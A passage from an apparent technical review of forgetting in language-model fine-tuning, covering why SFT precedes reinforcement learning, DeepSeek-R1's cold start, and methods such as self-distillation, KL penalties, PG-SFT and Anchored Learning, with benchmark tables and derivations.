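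The formula for a one-layer model helps explain the collapse. Prompts about people's home towns have similar wording, so their features overlap, and training on one shifts the model's activations for all of them in a common direction. This shift favours answers from B's list even when the question is about someone in A. Because a normalisation layer keeps the activations at a fixed overall size, the shift also shrinks the part that carries information about each individual. Once the model has learned the new individuals, the shift makes their answers harder to predict too, so training reverses it.

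To test this explanation, Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change from the logits for A's facts. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. A higher learning rate made the collapse deeper, so some of the extra forgetting at high rates may be temporary. This might also help explain why some early losses in Ren and colleagues' long reasoning runs disappeared later, although those runs taught mathematics instead of facts.

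The results were mixed in a real pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B. Its old facts recovered during training when the new facts were random details about invented people, but not when they were the manufacturers of real products. The type of product helps predict the type of manufacturer, so the common shift remains useful and training doesn't reverse it.

Palit and colleagues then edited the fine-tuned model by removing the largest single direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts with both kinds of training data, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also removed some of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version that was equally accurate on the new ones. So most of the lost knowledge can still be in the model even when further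 training doesn't restore it.

### Written answers and multiple choice

The gap between written and multiple-choice tests in Joshi and colleagues' experiments also hints at misdirection. It appeared even at the settings they considered best for the bar exam. The table shows Qwen 2.5 7B's scores before and after SFT on that task.

| Test | Type of answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | Fixed options | 71.8 | 71.6 |
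| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | Fixed options | 62.0 | 60.9 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | Fixed options | 71.0 | 71.2 |
| TruthfulQA (factual accuracy) | Fixed options | 47.9 | 39.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Written | 73.3 | 50.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Written | 72.3 | 52.9 |
| Programming | Written | 60.1 | 45.4 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | Written | 77.2 | 65.2 |

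If the model had lost knowledge broadly, its MMLU score should have fallen too. Because MMLU provides fixed answer options, a tendency to write in the wrong format or attempt the wrong task may not show up in the score.

But the two groups of tests measure different skills, and TruthfulQA fell by almost nine points even though it offers fixed options. Small errors also add up in long answers. If a solution has 20 steps and the chance of a mistake at each step rises from 1% to 3%, the chance of completing it correctly falls from 82% to 54%. So the model may have become slightly worse at mathematics rather than misunderstood what to do. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same skills in both formats, so that differences between skills don't affect the comparison.

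### Putting the original model back in charge

Some fine-tuned models clearly attempt the wrong task. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had learned to estimate the nutritional content of meals. When the user wrote "Hello, world!", it replied with a carbohydrate value. In another case, a model solved a mathematics problem correctly but did not follow an instruction to write only in lowercase.

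The SFT-as-context method answers each question in two stages. First, the fine-tuned model writes an answer. Then the original model receives the question and that answer, with an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains definite errors, and writes the final response. Neither model needs further training.

Tang and colleagues tested 19 pairs of models on 11 benchmarks. The table shows some of the averages, in per cent.

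| Type of fine-tuning and test | Original model | Fine-tuned model | SFT-as-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Mathematics: IFEval | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Coding: LiveCodeBench | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Coding: CoQA (questions about a passage) | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Nutrition: recognising requests not about food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |
| Nutrition: replying in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

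On average, the method kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and closed 94.2% of the gap in general abilities. The original model also seemed to use the first answer selectively. In the nutrition tests, 37% of its attention went to that answer when the question was about food, compared with 15% for other questions.

SFT-as-context is a useful way to avoid the effects of forgetting, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned model kept its old abilities, because the original model writes the final response and its weights never changed. The method would work just as well if fine-tuning had erased every general ability, as long as the fine-tuned model could still produce a useful first answer. It also requires developers to keep both models and run them one after the other.

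### Telling misdirection from overwriting

A convincing test has to use the fine-tuned model itself. These observations would help to separate the two explanations:

| Test of the fine-tuned model | If it is misdirected | If the ability is overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| A clearer prompt, or worked examples in the prompt | Performance returns | Performance stays low |
| Brief retraining on some old items, then testing on others | The untrained items return too | Only the retrained items return |
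| The same skill in written and multiple-choice form | Only the written score falls much | Both scores fall |
| Removing a shared direction from the weight change | Performance returns | Little changes |

The retraining test works best for unrelated facts, because learning one person's birthday doesn't reveal another's. For a general skill such as arithmetic, practice on some problems can teach a model to solve others, so researchers need to compare the retrained model's progress with that of a similar model that never had the skill.

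Success in any of these tests is more informative than failure. If a new prompt brings an ability back, the model must have kept it, but if ten prompts fail, an eleventh might still work.

Losses specific to individual facts look the most permanent. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, each old fact's internal representation gradually drifted towards the answers of new facts with similar prompts. These changes differ from fact to fact, so removing a common shift doesn't undo them, and they kept growing after the initial collapse. This gradual drift was the main cause of the losses for facts about B, whose answers came from the same list as the new ones. The four points that Zheng and colleagues could not recover by the end of training may be the same kind of loss. Small models with little spare capacity are also likely to lose some knowledge permanently.

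## Why is supervised fine-tuning used before reinforcement learning?

Developers use SFT before RL because RL can only strengthen answers that the model already gives some of the time. If a model almost never writes a valid tool call, RL has almost none to reward, whereas SFT can make tool calls common within a few updates. SFT pushes hardest on the demonstration tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability, which makes it fast but also disruptive. Researchers call a short round of SFT before RL a cold start. In recent experiments, cold starts made answers more readable and RL more stable, but they did not always raise the final score, and poor demonstrations lowered it.

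### The push on a rare token

Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if it contains a particular token, such as the marker that opens a tool call, and 0 otherwise. If the model writes that token with probability p, its success rate is also p, and RL pushes the token's logit up by p · (1 − p) on average. SFT on a demonstration that contains the token pushes the same logit up by 1 − p, which is 1/p times as much.

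| Probability p | SFT push | Average RL push | Expected successes in 512 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 0.0005 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 256 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 486 |

A batch of 512 samples is realistic. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes RL steps with 16 answers to each of 32 questions. If the rewarded token has a probability of one in a million, the first success comes after about 2,000 such steps on average. Until then every reward is zero, which gives no information about how to improve the model. The longest run described in the report lasted 10,400 steps, which would have produced about five successes at that probability.

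GRPO changes this only slightly. If only one of 16 answers succeeds, it gets an advantage of 3.87. This makes the average push on a very rare token almost four times as large, but still only about four millionths.

The table shows how much this difference matters for a model that chooses between only two tokens. It gives the number of steps of size 1 that each method needs to raise the rewarded token's probability above 0.5, assuming every RL update equals the average update.

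| Starting probability | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 8 steps | about 500,000 steps |
| 0.05 | 2 steps | 14 steps |

In a real RL run, the token's probability would stay flat for a long time and then jump when the model happened to sample a success, rather than climb as smoothly as it does in the table. But the table shows why a cold start can be short. Six SFT steps raise the probability from one in a million to 13%, and RL can then quickly raise it the rest of the way.

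When the probability of success is 0.5, RL's average push is at its maximum, and a group of 16 answers almost always contains both successes and failures to compare. SFT's push is now only twice as large, and RL has the advantage that it tends to stay near the starting model.

An answer can be extremely rare even if none of its tokens are. If a tool call begins with five tokens and the model gives each a probability of 6%, the probability of the whole sequence is less than one in a million. In RL, the model has to sample all five before it gets any reward. SFT immediately pushes each token's logit up by 0.94, because the demonstration supplies the preceding tokens.

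Some disruption is unavoidable when the rewarded answer is this rare. The filtering argument from earlier shows that the nearest policy that always succeeds has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the starting model, where p is the starting model's probability of success. This is 13.8 nats when p is one in a million and 0.69 nats when p is one half. A cold start covers part of this distance quickly, but it also trains the model to copy whatever else is in the demonstrations.

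### What a cold start teaches

Many cold starts mainly teach the model to write in a format that a program can parse. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to translate engineering requirements into signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on measurements over time. For example, an aircraft might have to exceed 10,000 feet at a speed of at least 200 knots at some point within half an hour. The model has to write this as a tree in JSON, a strict data format, with the time limit in seconds and the other values in metric units. If the program can't parse the tree, the answer earns no reward for its content.

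Before training, the structure of the model's output matched the correct formula for 11% of English requirements and 13% of Chinese ones. After a short cold start and 5,000 RL steps, the full system reached 56% and 49%. These figures don't separate the effects of the cold start and RL. With a starting rate of 11%, RL would probably have had some successes to reinforce even without demonstrations, so the cold start may have sped up learning rather than made it possible.

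RL can teach a format by itself if the model already follows it often enough. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes a model that turns business problems into mathematical optimisation problems and writes code to solve them. Partway through RL, the developers switched to a template that required a separate reasoning section. At first, 28% of the answers to validation problems never closed this section and 19% left it empty, and the share of problems solved fell from 46.6% to 33.1%. After 40 more RL updates, without any new demonstrations, no answers left the section empty, only 12% left it unclosed, and the model solved 49.4% of the problems.

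Demonstrations can also teach a model how to work through a task. A search agent has to learn when to search, which tool to use and when to stop, and a reward given only at the end provides little information about any of these decisions. Demonstrations can also make answers pleasant to read, which a reward for correctness doesn't encourage. This last use made cold starts widely known.

### DeepSeek-R1

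DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero using RL alone, starting from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. It prompted the model to reason first and then answer, with markers around each part. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the output followed this format. DeepSeek skipped SFT because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. It noted that human solutions often leave out the steps where the writer reflects on an approach or checks a result.

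RL worked for R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning first because the base model already succeeded often enough to learn from the reward. During RL, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, since nothing in the reward discouraged this.

For R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and began with SFT on thousands of long examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how the model reasons, notes that these included R1-Zero outputs that human annotators had filtered and corrected, although the exact mix is unknown. DeepSeek then ran RL with an extra reward for the proportion of words in the intended language, followed by a second round of SFT and then another of RL.

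The table shows scores at several points, in per cent.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero (RL only) | R1 after cold start | R1 after first RL stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (conversation) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
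| CNMO 2024 (Chinese olympiad mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |

Mathematics scores were lower after the cold start because a few thousand demonstrations taught R1 less mathematics than a full RL run taught R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes this to the small size of the dataset. The lower scores are not a case of forgetting, since R1 never went through R1-Zero's training. R1 still scored 59.0% on AIME after the cold start, far above the 15.6% at which R1-Zero started, so the cold start evidently taught much of the reasoning as well as the style.

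Later papers give different reasons for the cold start. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes it as a way to avoid instability early in RL. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes two reasons from DeepSeek's report, readability and better performance than R1-Zero.

The scores only partly support the claim about performance. After the first RL stage, R1 was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions and programming, but still worse at mathematics and science. The final model overtook R1-Zero on AIME, but it remained 9.3 points behind on the Chinese olympiad problems and 4.3 points behind on graduate-level science. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cold start, because the two models' training differed in other ways. One difference was the language reward, which DeepSeek found slightly reduced performance.

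### Does a cold start raise the final score?

Four experiments from 2026 compared RL after a cold start with RL alone, and their results differ.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to search the web and scientific papers, then write long answers with citations. For the cold start, GPT-5 wrote 16,000 demonstrations that included its searches as well as its answers. The researchers removed demonstrations with formatting errors and, for questions with short answers, demonstrations that got the answer wrong.

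The SLAI model's cold start was much smaller, with 1,410 demonstrations and 25 updates at a low learning rate of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. Its developers tested the model on 93 hard optimisation problems and measured the success rate on a single attempt and the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts.

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) introduces FactAgent, which searches for information, records facts and answers a question, writing each action in JSON. Its cold start was a form of Self-SFT, in which the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was fine-tuned on 600 of its own correct and properly formatted answers.

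In *VideoAuto-R1*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about videos. They tried a cold start on an existing dataset of written reasoning about videos.

| Experiment | Starting model | After SFT | RL alone | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, four research benchmarks | 31.9 | 53.9 | – | 65.6 |
| SLAI, one attempt | 26.9 | 18.8 | 33.9 | 35.9 |
| SLAI, eight attempts | 46.2 | 33.3 | 44.1 | 51.6 |
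| FactAgent, seven question sets | 34.9 | 32.3 | 51.2 | 49.5 |
| VideoAuto-R1, VideoMME | 66.0 | 60.1 | 66.1 | 61.7 |

DR Tulu provides the best evidence for a cold start. In a separate test, Shao and colleagues ran RL with the same data and settings from different starting models. RL without SFT improved the model dramatically, but the final model was worse than when RL followed SFT on just 5% of the demonstrations, or about 800 of them. Using the full set gave the best result. The cold start also took little compute, at 136 GPU-hours compared with 27,000 for the final RL run. The demonstrations came from a much stronger model, so they probably taught good research habits as well as the right format.

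SLAI's result looks stranger because SFT lowered the model's single-attempt score by eight points on the task it was learning, yet RL from that weaker model ended higher than RL from the original one. The choice of demonstrations may explain this. Nearly 29% of them were corrected solutions to problems that the base model had failed in every sample, where RL has no success to reinforce. RL alone made the model more reliable on a single attempt but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve in eight attempts, while running SFT first increased that number.

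The advantage over RL alone is less certain than it appears in the table. The two versions followed different RL schedules, and the 7.5-point difference is seven problems out of 93. RL from the base model reached 50.0% on validation problems similar to the training data, while the model with a cold start reached 46.6% in its first RL stage.

In FactAgent, a cold start made RL more stable but not more accurate. When RL began directly from the starting model, training sometimes collapsed and the model wrote garbled JSON that no program could execute. The researchers never saw this after a cold start. But when direct RL succeeded, it ended 1.7 points higher than RL after a cold start. This fits the p(1 − p) formula. The researchers collected 600 valid, correct answers by sampling from the starting model, so it must already have produced them fairly often, which gave RL enough successes to learn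 from.

In VideoAuto-R1, SFT lowered the VideoMME score by 5.9 points, and RL then recovered only 1.6 of them. On MVBench, another video benchmark, direct RL raised the score from 67.1% to 71.2%, while SFT followed by RL reached only 64.3%. Liu and colleagues blame the quality of the written reasoning used for SFT, which can distort a strong model's behaviour and give RL a poor starting point. SFT was also of little use here because a detailed system prompt was enough to make the model use the required format, and the researchers found that reasoning before answering often didn't help with questions about what a video shows.

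The score right after SFT is therefore a poor guide to whether a cold start was worthwhile. The score fell in three of the four experiments. Among those three, the final result after RL was better than RL alone in one, slightly worse in another and much worse in the third. A short RL run from each candidate model would be a better guide.

Developers can also check beforehand whether a model needs supervised fine-tuning before RL. If it produces no rewarded answers in 512 samples, its success rate is very probably below 0.6%, and fine-tuning first is likely to save a lot of time. If it succeeds in a tenth of the samples, RL can start without fine-tuning, and the remaining reasons to use demonstrations are readability, stability or the quality of the teacher.

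### Other ways to give RL a signal

Prompting and rewards for partial success can also deal with rare successes, without a cold start. R1-Zero and VideoAuto-R1 used prompts to get the right layout. The SLAI project rewarded partial success: code that ran but gave the wrong result received a reward of 0, code that described an impossible problem received −0.1, and code with a syntax error received −0.15. The model could then learn from a group of answers that were all wrong, as long as they were wrong in different ways.

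Changing the reward mattered more than the cold start did. With plain right-or-wrong rewards, the SLAI model solved 25.5% of the hard problems on a single attempt. Grading the failures raised this to 34.4%, and excluding answers that the system couldn't judge fairly, such as those that ran out of time, raised it to 35.9%.

The developers also tried inserting a stored correct answer whenever every sampled answer to a prompt was wrong. In the last quarter of training, the model's success rate on hard training problems rose from 4.4% to 37.8%. But its score on validation problems peaked at 49.7% and fell to 42.7% by the end of training, while standard GRPO peaked at 50.0% and ended at 48.0%. The model apparently learned the stored answers without learning to solve new problems of the same kind.

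### How long should a cold start be?

The formula suggests stopping SFT once the model regularly produces rewarded answers. Further SFT makes its answers more like the demonstrations and less varied, and the model learns nothing from GRPO when all the answers in a group are identical.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, split a fixed set of mathematics problems between SFT on a stronger model's solutions and RL, and varied the share used for each. The RL reward gave credit for correct answers and for following the stronger model's steps in order. Qwen3-4B did best when 30% of the data went to SFT. Beyond that, more SFT lowered final accuracy, which the researchers attribute to less varied exploration during RL.

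A simpler explanation, though, is that the decline may come from too little RL instead of too much SFT. Every problem the researchers moved to SFT left one fewer for RL, and in their main experiments RL with this reward reached 73.8%, compared with 70.2% for SFT. To test this explanation, they would have to vary the amount of SFT while keeping the RL data the same.

DR Tulu did keep the RL data the same, and its largest cold start was the best. But different skills needed different amounts of data. For long research answers, scores after SFT improved substantially with 5% of the demonstrations and hardly at all beyond 50%. For short factual questions that required several searches, scores kept improving up to the full set. Using all the demonstrations slightly lowered citation scores, but RL later restored them.

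The cold start has no standard length. FactAgent's took about 19 updates and SLAI's took 25, while DR Tulu's made five passes over 16,000 demonstrations. A few hundred examples may be enough to teach a layout, but teaching a weaker model how an expert does research takes more. The quality of the examples also limits how many are useful, since extra training on poor reasoning would have made the VideoAuto-R1 model still worse.

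### Why SFT usually comes first

SFT can undo what a model learned from RL, because its loss contains no reward. Suppose that after RL the model gives one correct wording 90% of the time, another correct wording 9% of the time and a wrong answer 1% of the time. One SFT step of size 1 towards the second wording changes the probabilities to 61%, 37% and 1.7%. The demonstration was correct, but the model is now more likely to be wrong, because some of the probability taken from the first wording went to the wrong answer.

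RL can correct such errors if it follows SFT, but if SFT comes last, its side effects remain in the finished model. RL lowers the probability of wrong answers, whatever their source, and raises the probability of the successful answers that SFT made possible. In the SLAI project, RL more than made up for the losses from SFT.

In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how SFT and RL change a model's weights. With the same amount of data and the same learning rate, SFT changed the weights much more in every layer. They then undid a randomly chosen half of each model's weight changes. Average accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 35.5% to 29.9% for the RL model, but only from 29.3% to 28.4% for the SFT model. Undoing a tenth of the SFT model's changes slightly improved it.

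Yuan and colleagues conclude that RL makes small weight changes that are nearly all necessary, while SFT makes large changes that are partly redundant. When SFT follows RL, it can overwrite RL's smaller changes. They expect the opposite result if RL makes the larger updates, so the order matters partly because of how developers usually train. Their experiment reversed weight changes at random, which is not the same as overwriting them with new training, so it supports this explanation only indirectly. The size of a weight change also predicted forgetting poorly in ParityMNIST.

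Developers sometimes use SFT after RL, and it need not cause harm if the demonstrations preserve what the model learned from RL. For R1's second round of SFT, DeepSeek sampled about 600,000 reasoning examples from the model that had just finished RL and kept only correct answers. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks. The resulting model scored 78.1% on AIME, compared with 74.0% for the RL model, and its score on a code-editing test rose from 25.6% to 44.8%. Some other scores fell, including the one on a test of Chinese academic knowledge, from 91.9% to 86.4%. The final round of RL brought that score back to 91.8%.

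## How can a model learn from demonstrations and forget less?

Developers can move the training target closer to what the model would already write, penalise changes to its predictions, or keep training its old abilities while it learns new ones. Each approach has reduced forgetting in some experiments, but few papers compared it with SFT at a lower learning rate.

Training a model only on its own correct answers, as Iterative SFT does, isn't enough when the model can rarely do the task. In *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on iGSM, a set of synthetic school mathematics problems. Iterative SFT raised the model's accuracy from 18.4% to only 29.4%. SFT on the demonstrations raised it to 100% but wiped out nearly all the other abilities they tested. The methods below are meant to use the demonstrations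 without causing that damage.

### Self-distillation

In 2024, Yang, Pang and colleagues proposed a simple way to bring the target closer to what the starting model would have produced. The model rewrites each demonstration in its own words, keeping the content, and is then trained on the results with ordinary SFT.

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) also trains the model on answers that it samples as it learns. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher:

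1. The student receives only the prompt and samples an answer.
2. The teacher receives the prompt and the demonstration, with an instruction to write its own response. It doesn't write one, but computes next-token probabilities at each position in the student's answer.
3. The optimiser adjusts the student to match those probabilities.
4. The teacher's weights move a small fraction α of the way towards the student's.

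The loss for a sampled answer ŷ is

L = Σ KL( π_T(·|x, c, ŷ_<t) ‖ π(·|x, ŷ_<t) )

where π_T is the teacher, c is the demonstration and the sum runs over positions t. The paper's derivation puts the student first in the KL divergence, but the experiments put the teacher first, as its authors later told Joshi and colleagues.

The gradient on the logit of token v is π(v) − π_T(v), so the student changes only where the demonstration changes the teacher's predictions. If the demonstration is "The answer is 25" but the model would normally begin with "Adding", SFT makes "Adding" less likely. The teacher may still give "Adding" a high probability with the demonstration in its context, and then SDFT leaves that probability largely unchanged and mainly corrects the number.

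This works only if the teacher can make good use of the demonstration. On a set of tool-use problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% without a demonstration and 100% with the matching demonstration in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found all of them valid. The teacher was also closer to the starting model than an SFT model was, with a KL(π‖π0) of 0.68 nats compared with 1.26.

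### What SDFT achieved and what it costs

In the main test of forgetting, one model learned chemistry questions, tool use and clinical reasoning, one after another. It kept its earlier skills as it learned new ones with SDFT, but with SFT its score on each skill fell soon after training moved to the next.

SDFT can also teach facts. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the model on questions about natural disasters in 2025, which its pretraining data did not cover. They also asked it indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

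| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 98 |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91 | 100 |

Another experiment used medical demonstrations without any written reasoning. SFT lowered the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its answers by 29%. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened answers by only 9%, because the teacher still reasoned at length.

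To check whether the student's own samples mattered, the researchers also trained students on fixed answers written by the teacher, much as in the 2024 method. On tool use, these students did better than those trained with ordinary SFT but worse than those trained with SDFT.

Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that SDFT takes 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and about four times as long. It also needs a fairly capable model. On chemistry, SDFT scored below SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, four points above it with 7 billion parameters and seven points above it with 14 billion. Student models sometimes pick up phrases such as "Based on the text", which make sense only from a teacher that was given a text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens removes most of these phrases. SDFT was also poor at getting a model to reason step by step if it didn't already do so, because the teacher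 stays close to the model's existing behavior.

The settings for the SFT models in these comparisons were chosen only for the new task. When Joshi and colleagues also chose settings for retention, SFT roughly matched SDFT on two of three tasks. SDFT also didn't protect every ability better than SFT did. After training on chemistry, the instruction-following score fell from 73.3% to 57.7% with SDFT and to 64.2% with SFT.

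### Where self-distillation fails

*Denser ≠ Better*, from July 2026, tests a closely related method called SDPO, in which the teacher receives extra information such as a correct solution or feedback. A model was trained on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. SDPO with a frozen teacher improved faster than GRPO at first, reaching 56.4% on mathematics compared with GRPO's 44.7%. But by the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, near its starting level, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before training. The GRPO model finished above the starting model in every category.

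A teacher that followed the student at α = 5% did even worse, and the model collapsed during the third task. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the student develops an odd behavior, the teacher copies it, and the loss reinforces it at every token. When the model was trained on mathematics alone, updating the teacher only every ten steps raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 71.8%.

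The paper also explains why sampling from the student doesn't guarantee that training ends at a nearby policy. By the earlier filtering argument, the nearest successful policy changes only the balance between right and wrong answers. But a teacher that has been shown one particular solution may also favour its layout or line of reasoning over others that are just as good. Matching this preference moves the student further from where it started without making it more successful.

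These results suggest a risk for SDFT but don't test it directly, because SDPO uses different information from SDFT and the experiments include no SFT baseline. An α of 5% isn't always harmful, since Joshi and colleagues found it better than 1% for SDFT on chemistry and the bar exam. In their main comparison, though, they trained on one task at a time, and the worst failures of SDPO appeared only after several tasks.

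### A penalty for leaving the starting model

With a penalty of λ · KL(π0‖π), the target of SFT becomes the mixture described earlier. To derive it, write out the loss at a position where the demonstrated token is d:

−ln π(d) + λ · Σ π0(v) · ln( π0(v) / π(v) )

The terms that depend on π are

−Σ ( 1[v = d] + λ · π0(v) ) · ln π(v)

where 1[v = d] is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for any other. The weights in brackets add up to 1 + λ. Dividing by that total turns them into probabilities:

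r(v) = λ/(1+λ) · π0(v) + 1/(1+λ) · 1[v = d]

So the penalised loss is (1 + λ) times the cross-entropy against the mixture r, plus a constant. The table adds a stronger penalty and the drift at each target to the earlier example, in which wording C is the demonstration.

| | A | B | C | Drift KL(π0‖r) at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| λ = 0 (plain SFT) | 0 | 0 | 1 | infinite |
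| λ = 1 | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.525 | 0.54 |
| λ = 4 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

With λ = 4, the model would still prefer A after training converged. This is harmless if A is as good as C, but if A were a mistake, the penalty would preserve it.

The penalty also has no effect on the first step. The gradient is (1 + λ) · (π(v) − r(v)), and when π equals π0 this simplifies to π0(v) − 1[v = d], the same as in plain SFT. The penalty pulls the model back only after it has moved, so it doesn't prevent damage from a first step that is too large. It also applies only to contexts in the demonstrations. As the two-weight model showed, limiting changes in those contexts may not protect an ability that the model uses elsewhere.

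### Adjusting the penalty for each step of an agent's work

Li and colleagues derived this mixture and tested it on agents that fix software bugs. In October 2026 they proposed Privilege-Guided SFT (PG-SFT), which replaces the fixed weight 1/(1+λ) with a weight α_k for each turn k of a demonstration. A turn is a stretch of reasoning followed by an action, such as running a command.

To set the weight, the frozen starting model scores the demonstrated tokens twice, once normally and once with a hint about the turn's action. Let b be a token's probability without the hint and s its probability with it. Then

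α_k = Σ max(s − b, 0) / Σ (1 − b)

with both sums over the tokens in the turn. If a turn has two tokens, and the hint changes their probabilities from 0.2 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 0.5, α_k is 0.4/1.2, or one third. The weight is high when knowing the action makes the rest of the turn predictable. It is low when the text remains surprising, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it reflects the demonstrator's habits more than the decision itself.

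Qwen3.5-4B was trained on 1,000 demonstrations, and the gain was measured on 89 bug-fixing problems. The drop below is averaged over tests of science, tool use and programming, and the drift is per token.

| Method | Gain (points) | Drop (points) | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.6 | 8.2 | 0.073 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 3.4 | 9.0 | 0.043 |
| Fixed weight of 0.35 | −4.5 | −2.0 | 0.006 |
| PG-SFT | 5.6 | −0.1 | 0.008 |

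PG-SFT learned as much as SFT and forgot nothing on average. The ordinary KL penalty cut drift by 40% without reducing forgetting, which is further evidence that drift on the new task is an imperfect predictor of forgetting.

The fixed weight of 0.35, which Li and colleagues chose to match PG-SFT's average, is a KL penalty with λ ≈ 1.9. It preserved the old abilities best, which counts against their conclusion that a fixed penalty isn't a reliable way to preserve abilities, but the model failed to learn. PG-SFT's advantage over this control was that it learned more, by nine problems out of 89. With a second model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, PG-SFT gained 10.1 points and lost 0.6, while SFT gained 14.6 and lost 12.5.

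PG-SFT needs the two scoring passes and the starting model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every demonstrated token. The experiments varied the training objective, so they don't show how SFT would have done at a lower learning rate.

### Anchored Learning

Anchored Learning, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, uses a target that moves during training. The developers first run ordinary SFT and freeze the result, π_SFT. They then go back to the starting model and repeat two steps:

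1. Mix the current model's predictions with those of π_SFT to make a target.
2. Train the current model to match the target on the new task's data.

If the mix is half and half and the model matches each target exactly, it covers half of the remaining distance in every round. A token with a probability of 0.05 in the starting model and 0.95 in π_SFT would rise to 0.50, 0.73, 0.84, 0.89 and 0.92 over five rounds. Each target is also provably close to the current model:

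KL(target‖π) ≤ α · KL(π_SFT‖π)

where α is the weight on π_SFT. (This bound is for mixing probabilities. The main experiments mix logits, which has a similar bound.)

The rounds converge on the predictions of π_SFT, the model that forgot so much, but only on the new task's prompts. Many settings of the weights give those same predictions, and the gradual path seems to lead to one that preserves more of the old abilities. The softer targets may also help, since they give a probability for every token instead of only indicating the demonstrated token.

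Wang and colleagues' comparison included SFT at a tenth of the usual learning rate. The table shows the gain for Qwen2.5-3B, followed by the average drop on six other tests, in points.

| Method | iGSM | MedCalc |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, rate of 10⁻⁵ | 81.6 / 55.4 | 44.1 / 54.5 |
| SFT, rate of 10⁻⁶ | 74.6 / 7.5 | 41.1 / 9.3 |
| SFT with a KL(π‖π0) penalty | 42.2 / 45.2 | 22.3 / 47.9 |
| Anchored Learning | 75.2 / 3.8 | 43.0 / 6.0 |

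Lowering the learning rate removed most of the forgetting. Anchored Learning then halved the remaining forgetting on iGSM, with nearly the same gain. About four fifths of that improvement came from one test, the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, on which the low-rate model scored 0.4% and the anchored model 18.4%. The two models' scores differed little on the other five tests, four of which were programming tests.

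With Llama 3.2 3B on iGSM, Anchored Learning had a larger advantage over low-rate SFT. It gained 82.8 points and the average of the other scores rose slightly, while low-rate SFT gained only 48.2 points. That learning rate was probably too low for Llama, and the researchers tested no rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵.

Anchored Learning slowed forgetting over a series of tasks but didn't stop it. When Qwen learned iGSM, MedCalc and instruction following in turn, its iGSM score fell from 93.6% to 70.0% with Anchored Learning, and from 93.0% to 33.0% with SFT at a low learning rate. Anchored Learning typically takes 1.5 to 2 times as much time and memory as SFT, and it requires a finished SFT model first.

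### Rehearsal with text the model writes itself

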